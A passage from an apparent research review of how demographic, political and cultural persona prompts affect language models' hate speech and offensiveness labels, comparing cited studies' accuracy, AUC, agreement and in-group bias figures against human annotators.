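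As with the offensiveness ratings, a model that starts out too strict will score better under almost any profile that makes it more lenient. A judge that called all 500 posts normal would be off by one step on 75 posts and by two steps on 124, giving a label error of .646, which is better than Mistral's .717 without a profile. Its macro-F1 would be only .25, so macro-F1 is a useful check on this kind of gain. The profiles reduced Mistral's label error but barely raised its macro-F1, from .456 to an average of .459, which is what one would expect if they had mainly made Mistral more lenient.

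The gains were also largest on posts where leniency helps most. Of the 500 posts, 294 attacked no particular group, and most of these were normal. The best profile cut Mistral's error on these 294 posts from .967 to .709, a drop of about .26. The best profile cut it by only .10 to .12 on posts about gender, race or religion.

The atheist, white and not-lonely profiles were Mistral's top three for posts about race and again for posts about religion. This suggests that the profiles didn't supply a group's point of view, because the best profile should then have depended on whom the post attacked. Not being lonely also has no obvious connection to recognizing racism or religious hatred. Yang and colleagues found that the best-performing profiles generally had lower over-flagging rates.

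When the model already flags too little, the same leniency should make its labels less accurate. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities, where much of the hate is implicit. Without a profile, Gemini 2.0 Flash missed between 33% and 62% of the hateful statements, depending on the group they attacked. One-line identity profiles made it miss more, and its F1 score fell for all six groups. For hateful statements about women, it missed 46% without a profile, 60% with a female profile and 69% with a male profile.

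The model scored higher with the woman profile than with the man profile, and for all six groups it scored higher with a member's profile than with an outsider's. The profiles therefore carried some relevant information, but the model still did better without either.

The AUC can help distinguish better judgment from a shifted threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so making the model stricter or more lenient across the board doesn't change it. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) measured both accuracy and AUC against the labels of individual annotators whose backgrounds were known. Adding the annotator's demographics to a Llama 2 prompt raised accuracy on hate speech from 41% to 69% but lowered the AUC from .730 to .708.

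Their result for Mistral 7B on the POPQUORN comments is more extreme. Accuracy rose from 45% to 75%, but the AUC fell from .547 to .466, which is worse than chance. With demographics in the prompt, the model gave nearly every comment the more common label. Accuracy alone would suggest that both profiles improved the predictions.

### The words behind the label

No profile significantly improved the choice of cited words in any of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, and several made it significantly worse. The average losses were small, at 1.5 points of token F1 for Mistral and Qwen and 0.4 for GPT-OSS. Human annotators don't agree closely on these words either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .49 in *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

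Even so, labels that improve while the rationale gets worse are a warning sign. If a profile had helped Mistral read posts as the annotators did, Mistral should have cited the same words as they did more often. A general shift towards leniency can correct many labels at once, because there are only three to choose from, but it can't pick out the right five or six words in a post. In practice, a moderator who sees the cited words as an explanation would get a slightly worse explanation along with a label that scores better.

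However, the label and rationale scores are harder to compare directly than they appear, because they cover different sets of posts. The label scores cover all 500 posts, while the rationale scores cover only the 199 that annotators had called offensive or hateful, since normal posts have no highlighted words. Much of the gain in label scores therefore came from posts with no rationale to score. Comparing both scores on the same posts would be a better test.

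The model may also cite words that did not produce its label. Muscato and colleagues distinguish a *plausible* rationale, which resembles the one people give, from a *faithful* one, which reflects how the model reached its decision. A common test of faithfulness is to delete the cited words and see how far the model's confidence in its label drops. Yang and colleagues measured only plausibility and acknowledge that the rationales may not be faithful.

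For one post, changing the reader profile changed GPT-OSS's label but had little effect on the words it cited. The post's writer marvels that white South Africans look like office workers even in swimwear, and most annotators had labelled it hate speech. GPT-OSS gave the same label when its profile was a person with higher education. It labelled the post offensive for a person with no formal education and for a left-wing person, and normal for a right-wing person.

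The reasoning also differed in style. The higher-education version discussed power dynamics and how moderation rules treat protected groups, while the version with no formal education used "ain't" and concluded that the writer was poking fun. Yang and colleagues see this as stereotyped reasoning. Yet all four versions picked out the word "white". The researchers chose the example because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

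### What agreement between profiles means

Yang and colleagues also measured how often profiles within one category, such as the three races, led to the same label. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Agreement between profiles | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-Medium | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, political views | .81 | .57 | .52 |
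| Labels, other attributes | .84–.86 | .83–.89 | .52–.66 |
| Cited words, all attributes | .71–.76 | .75–.83 | .65–.68 |

An alpha of .81 to .86 means that GPT-OSS usually gave a post the same label whichever profile the model was given. Yang and colleagues conclude that profiles do little to steer models. Adding more GPT-OSS profiles to a simulated audience would therefore mostly repeat the same labels. Mistral was similar except on politics, where its left-wing profile labelled far more posts as hate speech than the other two political profiles did.

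Real annotators agree much less than the simulated readers do. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of .46 for HateXplain's labels, and Muscato and colleagues report .42. But this gap exaggerates how little the models respond to a change of profile, because real annotators differ in many ways besides race or age, and because Yang and colleagues left out the posts on which all three annotators disagreed. If real groups judge most posts alike on average, profiles that mostly agree could be accurate. We can't check this with HateXplain without knowing who the annotators were.

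Low agreement between profiles doesn't prove that steering worked. Qwen's man and woman profiles disagreed on 28% of posts, but some of that disagreement may be random variation between runs. With the same profile, a reader with no formal education, GPT-OSS labelled a post comparing antifa to Nazis as offensive in one run and as hate speech in another. Isolating the effect of the profile would require comparing the disagreement between two profiles with the disagreement between repeated runs of one profile.

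Profiles can also have a large effect in the wrong direction. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, asked 293 people, mostly students and researchers, to judge 20 posts and report their Myers–Briggs type, a popular personality classification with limited scientific support. "Feeling" types tended to label more posts as hate speech than "thinking" types. Yuan and colleagues then gave these types as profiles to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All four models leaned more towards the hate speech label with "thinking" profiles, the opposite of the survey result.

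The simulated personality types also disagreed with each other more than the real ones did. In Qwen 2.5, two profiles that differed in only one of the four personality traits disagreed on 63% of tweets, while most of the human types gave broadly similar answers. Twenty posts are too few to measure the human differences precisely, but the model appears to exaggerate them strongly.

### Matching profiles with real groups

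Yang and colleagues compared the profiles with six groups of annotators from *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023): Black, Latino and White annotators, each divided into people under 36 and people over 37. The annotators judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, answered multiple-choice commonsense questions, and highlighted the words that supported their answers. Yang and colleagues gave the same 263 sentences and 500 questions to the three models, using 12 profiles that combined an age of 25 or 45 with a gender and an ethnicity.

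Matching the profile to the group did not significantly improve the labels or the cited words. Averaged over all profiles and groups, the label scores of GPT-OSS and Mistral changed by less than a percentage point. Qwen's fell by 3.3 points on film reviews and 1.3 on commonsense questions.

Matching the profile to a group's age and ethnicity made little difference. Across three models, two tasks and six groups, the profile that best predicted a group's labels had that group's age and ethnicity in four of 36 cases. Picking profiles at random would give about six, because two of the 12 profiles fit each group. The scores were so close that which profile came first was probably mostly noise, which also suggests that the profiles added little.

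Adding a profile reduced the match with older African American annotators more than with any other group, especially in Mistral and Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the profiles pushed the models towards a stereotype of this group. A simpler reason may also be that the match started higher. Without a profile, all three models matched this group's labels better than any other group's on both tasks, so a disruptive prompt had more room to lower the match.

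The cited words best matched those highlighted by older White annotators, with or without profiles. On film reviews, GPT-OSS without a profile scored a token F1 of .650 against older White annotators and .518 against young Black annotators. Part of this gap also exists among people. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that the words White annotators highlighted were on average more similar to everyone else's, while those young Black annotators highlighted were the least similar.

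These are fairly weak tests of whether profiles can work. Each group's answer to an item came from a single person. On film reviews, the models without profiles already scored between 93% and 99% against every group's labels, so a profile could improve little. The words the models cited had far more room for improvement, with token F1 between about .45 and .65 across the two tasks, but matching profiles didn't reliably bring them closer to the words the group cited.

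## Political profiles and content moderation

On HateXplain, Mistral's judgments differed more between political profiles than between profiles of age, race or religion. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested political profiles on a much larger scale to see whether they change how much content a model flags as hateful, and whether they make the model protect the profile's own political side.

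### Choosing the profiles

The researchers began with 200,000 short, machine-written descriptions of people from a collection called PersonaHub. Six models answered the 62-question Political Compass Test as each person described. The test plots economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top. A top-right profile is therefore authoritarian and economically right-wing, and a bottom-left profile is libertarian and economically left-wing.

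For each model, Civelli and colleagues picked 400 extreme profiles, 100 from each corner. They scored profiles on distance from the centre (weighted 60%) and closeness to the corner's diagonal (40%), which favours profiles that are extreme on both axes. For posts about politics, they used a second set of 400, the 200 profiles furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

Some of these descriptions state a political view, such as a socialist advocate who argues against free trade, but others don't. For example, the libertarian-left corner includes a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball, and the authoritarian-left corner includes a school principal who resists change. A profile's "politics" here means the answers the model gave under that profile, and each model had its own set.

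Those answers also depend on how researchers give the test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave it to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using 300 prompt variations per condition, and found that the wording, language and answer format all changed the scores. Civelli and colleagues used a single prompt. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets an economic score of 0 and a social score of +4.36 on a scale from −10 to +10, so a bias toward the first option can look like authoritarianism.

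### Stable accuracy, different thresholds

Three text models given the corner profiles judged whether each of 10,000 texts was hate speech, and three vision models did the same for 458 memes. The profiles barely changed average accuracy on the texts. Qwen2.5-32B rose from .808 without a profile to .813 with one, and Llama-3.1-70B from .780 to .783. Two of the vision models lost about one percentage point or less. The third, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from .638 to .573 because with the profiles it flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes and missed most of the hateful ones.

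The table compares opposite corners for the text models. Precision is the share of flagged texts that were labeled hateful in the dataset, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the model flagged.

| Model and profile | Texts flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, top right | 28.9% | .515 | .687 | .792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, bottom left | 31.3% | .499 | .720 | .783 |
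| Qwen2.5-32B, top right | 29.1% | .555 | .742 | .814 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, bottom left | 32.5% | .533 | .796 | .803 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, top right | 31.5% | .511 | .738 | .789 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, bottom left | 36.7% | .495 | .835 | .779 |

These figures imply that about 2,180 of the 10,000 texts were hateful. With a top-right profile, Llama-3.1-70B flagged about 1,610 of them, along with about 1,540 harmless texts. With a bottom-left profile, it flagged about 1,820 hateful texts and 1,850 harmless ones. Switching from the top-right to the bottom-left profile therefore reduced missed hateful texts by about 210, or more than a third, and added about 310 false alarms, an increase of a fifth. Accuracy fell by only one point because it counts both kinds of error equally, so most of the change cancels out.

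About 40% of the extra flags were correct, compared with about half of all flags. A lower threshold for flagging would produce this pattern, because the texts it adds are less clear-cut.

Bottom-left profiles flagged the most content in five of the six models, but the other corners followed no consistent order. In the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, bottom-right profiles flagged less than top-right ones, although Civelli and colleagues describe both libertarian (bottom) corners as quicker to flag. The main results give only accuracy and F1 for models without a profile, so they don't show whether bottom-left profiles made a model stricter than its default or top-right profiles made it more lenient.

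Debevc and colleagues found a similarly modest effect with profiles that explicitly stated a political position. On a balanced sample from the same hate speech dataset, the average probability of a hate speech label varied across political profiles with a standard deviation of at most .13. The same kind of profile had a large effect on the political test. Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 on the economic axis with a Marxist profile and +6.94 with a laissez-faire one. A profile's effect on a model's stated politics is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model's moderation.

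### Attacks on the profile's own side

The hateful texts among the 10,000 attacked people for their race, religion, gender or sexuality, so they had little to do with a reader's party loyalty. Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups and were all labelled hateful in the dataset. The table gives the odds of flagging a post under a left-wing profile divided by the odds under a right-wing one. A value above 1 means left-wing profiles led to more flagging.

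| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The small Llama model flagged more posts under left-wing profiles than under right-wing ones, whichever side the posts attacked. The two larger models flagged attacks on either side more often under profiles from that side than under profiles from the other. Llama-3.1-70B flagged attacks on left-wingers 61% of the time under left-wing profiles and 41% under right-wing ones. It flagged attacks on right-wingers 63% of the time under left-wing profiles and 76% under right-wing ones.

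Pooling all the posts hides this reversal. Llama-3.1-70B's overall odds ratio of 1.65 makes the left-wing profiles look stricter in general. But its overall flag rates are close to its rates for attacks on the left, which suggests that most of the 688 posts attacked the left. A sample with more attacks on the right would have given a lower ratio.

The test also has no harmless posts, so flagging more posts always improves the score. This means it can't show whether a model given a political profile would flag ordinary criticism of that profile's side.

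Civelli and colleagues treat the defence of one's own side as a bias that could go unnoticed in a seemingly neutral moderator. However, they prompted the model to judge strictly from the profile's perspective and to reflect the person's likely biases and sensitivity to hateful content. A larger model may defend its assigned side more simply because it follows such instructions better. This bias would be a serious fault in a neutral moderator, but a simulated partisan should show some of it if real partisans do.

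### Agreement within and across ideologies

Civelli and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of profiles with Cohen's kappa, which is read the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. On the 10,000 texts, profiles from the same corner agreed slightly more than profiles from different corners. The gap was .010 in Llama-3.1-8B (.836 against .826), .028 in Qwen2.5-32B and .038 in Llama-3.1-70B. On the political posts, the gaps were much larger, at .092, .122 and .169 respectively.

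The gap was also larger in the 32-billion-parameter vision version of Qwen than in the 7-billion-parameter one, so it increased with model size in both same-family comparisons. However, two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general effect of size.

On political posts, profiles in the larger Llama model agreed with each other less than those in the smaller one. Agreement between profiles on the same political side fell from .654 in the small model to .583 in the large one, and agreement between opposing sides fell further, from .562 to .414.

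Profiles in some corners of the political compass are less coherent than others. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, authoritarian-left profiles agreed slightly more with authoritarian-right profiles than with each other. Debevc and colleagues found that models had trouble playing an authoritarian left-winger. With the smallest model excluded, about three quarters of the economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48% of the social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, which is no better than chance.

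Eight months earlier, the same group had concluded in *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025) that political profiles have minimal impact. They tested one vision model, Idefics3, with 60 corner profiles. On 1,000 memes, average agreement was .863 between profiles from the same corner and .851 between profiles from different corners. In the October paper, the figures for the same model on other memes were .863 and .843.

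The two papers report nearly the same results and differ mostly in how they describe them. The October paper calls the gap statistically significant, but 400 profiles form 79,800 pairs, while 60 profiles form only 1,770. With 79,800 pairs, even a gap of .010 is significant. The pairs also overlap, since each profile appears in 399 of them, so the p-values are a poor guide to whether a gap matters.

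The October paper adds larger models, flag rates and posts about politics, and those posts provide the strongest evidence of partisan judgment. The February paper also found weak evidence of it. When Civelli and colleagues took 40 profiles from the economic extremes and explicitly called them left- or right-leaning, the agreement gap rose from about .01 to .05 on a set of tweets with images, but stayed below .02 on the original memes. Political profiles thus have a small effect on judgments of most hateful content, and a considerable one when the content is about politics and the model is large enough to simulate the profile.

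### Do real partisans judge this way?

No human partisans rated the posts that Civelli and colleagues used, so the comparison has to come from other studies.

The models mostly get the direction of partisan differences in general strictness right. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, asked 3,357 Americans whether they would remove various hateful posts if they ran a social network. For most kinds of post, Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say they would. The closest measure for the models is the difference in recall between bottom-left and top-right profiles, which was 10 points in Llama-3.1-70B, 5 in Qwen2.5-32B and 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. If anything, the models understated the gap, although removing a post is not the same as calling it hate speech.

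However, conservative raters are sometimes stricter than others, depending on the content. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), they rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than other raters did. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues had Democrats, Republicans and Independents rate YouTube comments on cable news videos. Among the general comments containing one common swear word, Republicans marked 94% as offensive and Democrats 88%. A model that becomes more lenient on all content when given a conservative profile would get the direction of these differences wrong.

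When Democrats and Republicans differ in their support for removing false headlines, the gap can come partly from one party wanting more removal in general and partly from people protecting headlines that suit their party. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* separates these two causes, and reports that the probability of supporting removal of false headlines was .69 for Democrats and .34 for Republicans.

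Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) ran the closest human counterpart to the Reddit test in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*. They showed 316 Democrats and Republicans 24 abusive and 24 mildly critical comments, and asked them to flag any they found offensive and would normally report. The comments aimed at Democrats and those aimed at Republicans differed only in the party's name.

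The table compares their results for abusive comments with those of the models. The last column shows how much higher the odds of flagging were when a comment attacked the reader's own side. It is calculated by dividing the odds ratio for attacks on Democrats by the odds ratio for attacks on Republicans, which cancels out any difference in general strictness, and then taking the square root.

| | Attacks on Democrats: left / right | Attacks on Republicans: left / right | Own-side odds ratio |
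|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% / 42% | 51% / 41% | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% / 44% | 45% / 51% | 1.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65% / 49% | 56% / 68% | 1.81 |
| Real partisans | 46% / 42% | 46% / 55% | 1.31 |

Real partisans defend their own side, and Qwen2.5-32B showed this tendency to about the same degree. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost none of it. Llama-3.1-70B showed it much more strongly than the people in this experiment. Its ratio also exceeded the highest in Enock and colleagues' four other experiments, which was 1.63 for misogynistic abuse in the abortion debate.

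The apparent exaggeration may arise because the profiles came from the economic extremes, while the people were ordinary party supporters. Committed partisans might well show a ratio of 1.8. The ratio also varies with the group being attacked. For attacks on "left-wingers" and "right-wingers", the same calculation gives 1.49 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2.03 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Among the real partisans, only Republicans showed the bias. They flagged 55% of the abuse aimed at their own party and 42% of the abuse aimed at the other, while Democrats flagged 46% of both. The Reddit test can't show whether the models share this asymmetry, because the posts attacking each party were different and may have differed in severity. Testing the models on the comments Enock and colleagues used, with the party names swapped, would settle this with little effort.

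The setting also affects people's judgments. When participants saw abuse of both sides of the abortion debate in one feed, the own-side odds ratio dropped from 1.63 to 1.17. Civelli and colleagues' models judged each post in a separate prompt, so their results leave out this effect.

A model's idea of a partisan may also not reflect how partisans really judge content. Solomon and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on which kinds of hate speech most deserved removal, but didn't realise it. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people and overestimated how often they would remove posts attacking White people. Models learn from text written by people with such misconceptions, so a simulated Republican could judge posts the way others imagine Republicans do.

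Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters what members of other parties would find offensive. Democrats and Independents agreed well with each other about what would offend Republicans, but they were often wrong, so high agreement among simulated right-wing readers is weak evidence that they judge as real ones do. When GPT-3.5 was told to answer as a member of one party and predict what would offend another, its answers matched a majority vote of automated classifiers better than they matched the human answers. Republican judgments may also be harder to learn from data. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), models trained on Republicans' labels for comments about LGBTQ+ people scored lower than models trained on Democrats' or Independents' labels.

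## Cultural profiles: does the label help, or the knowledge that comes with it?

A political profile usually leaves the model to infer how a partisan would react. A cultural profile can do no more than name a country or region, or it can also supply facts about the place. If the facts are what improves the model's judgments, a user could put them in the prompt and skip the role-play, but wouldn't need to collect them if the label is enough.

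*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of a cultural label from the effect of the knowledge that comes with it. It used scenes that look ordinary in most of the world but are offensive in one region. In one, a man in a bright green cap poses beside his wife and her colleague. In part of East Asia, the cap mocks a man whose wife is unfaithful.

### Seven judges and 13,357 scenes

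Jang and colleagues collected symbols, gestures and practices documented as offensive in at least two sources, such as catalogues of hate symbols and legal registers. A language model then wrote 10,709 scenes around 1,452 of them, covering East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America. Another 2,648 scenes served as controls and depict harm that is obvious without local knowledge, such as a hooded figure pointing a handgun at a terrified clerk.

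Qwen3.5-27B read a short structured description of each scene and rated, from 0 to 10, how strongly the image would count as a named kind of harm, such as mockery or religious harm. It rated every scene under six regional profiles and once without a cultural profile.

Each regional profile described a cultural anthropologist and included a paragraph on the region's history, taboos and coded references, plus an instruction to consider subtle or coded forms of harm. The seventh judge was told that it had no particular cultural background and should use only general knowledge, so it was not quite an unconditioned judge.

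On the culture-specific scenes, the judge for the scene's own region gave an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 without a cultural profile. On the controls, the averages were 6.63 with the profile and 6.65 without it. Jang and colleagues conclude that the regional profiles helped the model recognise local codes and did not simply make it harsher.

That conclusion fits some kinds of harm better than others. The gap for political codes was positive in every region and reached 2.15 points in East Asia. The profiles raised scores for sexual content by 0.90 points on the culture-specific scenes but also by 0.70 on the controls, so most of that rise looks like general harshness.

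The result also depends on the wording of the prompts. In a pilot with 120 scenes, Jang and colleagues told every judge to consider coded meanings and told the regional judges not to inflate their scores. The gap was −0.10 with those two instructions and +0.59 without them. Jang and colleagues argue that the hint about coded meanings told the judge without a cultural profile what to look for. But such a hint can only help if the model has already learned some of the codes, so part of the 0.82 gap may reflect knowledge that the model had but wasn't using.

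### Does each judge recognise its own region's codes?

To check that the profiles did more than make the model suspicious, Jang and colleagues compared the regional judges with each other:

specificity = score from the scene's own regional judge − average score from the other five regional judges

All six judges' prompts described them as anthropologists and included the same instruction to look for coded meanings, so the subtraction removes whatever those shared parts contribute. The last column of the table is calculated from the published gap for each region.

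| Region of the scenes | Own judge | Other five judges | Specificity | No cultural profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 7.52 | 6.17 | 1.35 | 6.27 |
| East Asia | 7.31 | 5.99 | 1.32 | 6.36 |
| Middle East | 7.17 | 6.46 | 0.71 | 6.22 |
| Europe | 7.93 | 7.30 | 0.63 | 7.38 |
| South America | 8.17 | 7.54 | 0.62 | 7.54 |
| South Asia | 8.10 | 7.52 | 0.58 | 7.37 |

Specificity averaged 0.85, which puts the other regions' judges at about 6.89, almost the same as the model without a cultural profile. A profile for the wrong region made almost no difference on average, even though it included an expert identity and an instruction to look for hidden meanings. This is good evidence that something specific to the region matters, but it doesn't show whether the label or the notes are responsible, because the two always changed together.

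Some of the regional profiles mentioned codes that appeared in the scenes, such as the neo-Nazi number 1488. Jang and colleagues dropped every scene whose code or general theme appeared in its region's profile, about a third of the total. The gap fell from 0.82 to 0.63 overall, and from 0.55 to 0.25 in Europe. So the gap came partly from answers already in the profiles, but in most regions the model also made connections that the profile didn't spell out.

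The finding replicated in part when Jang and colleagues gave a shorter East Asia profile to eight other models. In seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the profile raised scores on the East Asian scenes by 0.40 to 0.82 points, while the smallest Qwen model barely changed. The profile also raised those seven models' scores on the controls, by 0.13 to 0.34. In GPT-5.4, scores rose by 0.40 on the culture-specific scenes and 0.20 on the controls, so general harshness could account for half of the culture-specific rise. Culture-specific scores again rose more than control scores, but the near-zero difference on the controls did not replicate. Because the replication used only one profile, it couldn't measure specificity.

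### Swapping the notes

In the knowledge-swap test, Jang and colleagues kept the East Asia judge's label but replaced its notes with Europe's, which cover topics such as neo-Nazi number codes and Holocaust denial. They left the anthropologist's identity, the instruction to look for coded meanings, the task and the prompt length unchanged, then rescored the East Asian scenes and their controls. They also ran a judge with no notes.

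| Notes in the prompt | Average score on East Asian scenes |
|---|---|
| East Asia's | 7.67 |
| None | 7.45 |
| Europe's | 7.16 |

When a model posed as an East Asian expert, notes on East Asia worked better than notes on Europe, with a score difference of 0.51, so the content of the notes clearly matters. The difference was about one point for religious and sexual codes and close to zero for privacy violations and gore, which can be recognized without local knowledge.

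Only 0.22 of the 0.51 points came from the right notes improving on no notes. The other 0.29 came from the wrong notes making results worse, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the model searching for symbols that weren't there. Some of that harm was unrelated to local codes. The difference between the two sets of notes was 0.30 points larger on the culture-specific scenes than on the controls, which implies that Europe's notes also made results on the controls about 0.21 points worse, even though recognising a scene such as an armed robbery requires no knowledge of East Asia.

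The wrong notes may also do less damage on scenes from outside East Asia. The other regions' judges fell furthest below the judge with no cultural profile on East Asian scenes (5.99 against 6.36), but they scored slightly above it on Middle Eastern and South Asian scenes. A swap test on those two sets of scenes might show that the wrong notes do no harm.

How much the label contributes is still unclear. The paper calls the judge without notes both the East Asia judge and the culture-blind judge, which doesn't establish whether that judge kept its identity as an anthropologist. If it did, the 0.22 is what the notes add to the label. Otherwise, the 0.22 is the combined effect of the label and the notes, and should match the 0.95 gap for East Asia in the main experiment, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain.

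The swap test shows that information changes the judgments when the label is fixed, but it doesn't show whether the label has any effect once the information is fixed. One way to test this would be to give a judge East Asia's notes but no regional identity. If it scored as high as the anthropologist, users could drop the role-play.

### Could the judges be over-reading?

A simulated reader is supposed to react as people in the region do. Jang and colleagues' judges are a poor model of this because an anthropologist briefed on coded references is not an ordinary reader. The benchmark's curators estimated that 59% of the culture-specific scenes were hard to decode and another 20% needed expert knowledge. Many people in the region might notice nothing in those scenes, and a simulated reader that rated the scenes 8 would then be wrong about its audience.

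The benchmark also can't detect false alarms on harmless scenes. Jang and colleagues selected every culture-specific scene because it was harmful in its region, so a higher score always counts as an improvement. The controls are harmful too, so they can show whether a profile makes the model harsher about obvious harm, but not whether it makes the model rate harmless photographs as insulting.

This matters because many of the scenes could also be harmless. One item for political harm in the Middle East shows a young man's framed portrait hanging in the street, with fresh flowers around it. The picture could glorify a killer, but the same description would fit a memorial to someone who died in a traffic accident. Jang and colleagues call their own treatment of South American folk saints provisional, because many law-abiding people venerate these saints.

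Even without a cultural profile, the model seems to read a lot into these scenes. It gave the supposedly ordinary scenes 6.92 out of 10, more than the 6.65 it gave the openly harmful controls. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of harm, and the prompt named the kind of harm to look for, which probably raised the scores. Still, if the model gives unremarkable scenes nearly 7 when told what to look for, it could easily give high scores to harmless ones. A better test would add scenes with the same local objects but no offensive meaning, such as a green cap on a man walking his dog.

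*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the risk is real. It measured over-sensitivity directly and found rates between 9% and 47%, depending on the model. It also found cases where a model recognised a taboo when asked about it but still violated it, so supplying the knowledge may not be enough.

At least one native speaker from the relevant region reviewed each culture-specific scene, and Jang and colleagues dropped those that the reviewer didn't confirm as harmful. But the six regions had only 26 reviewers in total, with two covering South America's 1,893 scenes, and they didn't supply ratings from a cross-section of the population. Their approval supports the claim that a scene *can* offend in its region, but doesn't show how many people it would offend or how strongly. There is therefore no reference group for calculating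 an alignment score.

### Is a country name a placebo?

Most cultural profiles give only a country or something associated with one, without any notes. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, asked whether such cues have any effect beyond that of an irrelevant cue. They borrowed the logic of a drug trial, in which a treatment has to outperform a placebo, not just no treatment.

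Mukherjee and colleagues used nine kinds of cue. Four were cultural (a country, a personal name, a food and a word for a relative), and five were placebos (a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number). Each kind had 30 versions, and they tried each version in five wordings on 200 questions. Half the questions came from datasets on etiquette and culture-dependent inference, and half from datasets on exam subjects and common-sense ethics, where culture should matter little.

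If a model were responding to the cultural meaning of the cues, its answers should have changed most when a cultural cue was paired with a cultural question. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. Answers from Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues. On the exam questions, naming India changed 7 of Llama 3's 50 answers, while mentioning biryani changed 14.

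The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why. One question was whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. Answering as a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama assessed the sentence's grammar and found that acceptable, but as a learner of Java it treated the question as a moral one and answered no.

In the preprint, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that these results cast doubt on cultural prompting as a way to detect or correct bias. In the published version, they limited the doubt about detecting bias to models whose answers are unstable under arbitrary cues. They also noted that some of the supposedly neutral questions were culturally sensitive, which makes variation on those questions weaker evidence against cultural prompting.

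In the placebo test by Schäfer and colleagues, demographic profiles had more systematic effects than house numbers and star signs. *To Generate or Discriminate?*, by Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (also an author of the placebo paper), points out that prompt wording, decoding settings and the difficulty of producing an answer can all make a model look culturally biased when the task design is at fault.

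The main weakness of the 2024 test is that it measures how much the answers change, not whether they change in the right direction. In the knowledge-swap test, the notes for Europe, effectively a placebo for East Asian scenes, moved the score by 0.29, while the relevant notes moved it by only 0.22. Judged by size alone, the relevant notes would look no better than the placebo. But they raised the scores of scenes that a native speaker had confirmed as harmful, while the notes for Europe lowered them.

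### Country names checked against people

Early comparisons with real people used surveys of broad values and were encouraging. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models' default answers favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and that naming another country could reproduce meaningful cultural differences. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a standard survey of cultural values and named six countries. Seven models' answers moved closer to the named culture, but the models did poorly on Japan and China, even though two of them came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

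A model can move towards a country's general values more easily than it can predict how the country's people judge a particular act. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested the harder task in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They compared model estimates with the ratings of 25,422 people in 90 societies, who had judged how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating from the society's name alone. As in Amin and colleagues' study, the models were predicting a group's average rather than judging in character.

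The models were poor at estimating which societies were stricter. Across societies, their estimates correlated with the real ratings at only .23 to .33 on average, depending on the model. The estimated differences between societies were also less than half their real size. Demographic profiles often have the opposite effect and exaggerate differences, possibly because they ask the model to play a character, whereas here the models were estimating an average.

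The weak correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the truth (.27) is a bigger problem than the small size of the differences it estimated between societies. At that correlation, squared error is lowest when estimates vary about 27% as much as the truth, and GPT-5's varied 49% as much. By this rough calculation, its estimates already varied more than their correlation with the truth justified, and stretching them to a realistic spread would make them less accurate.

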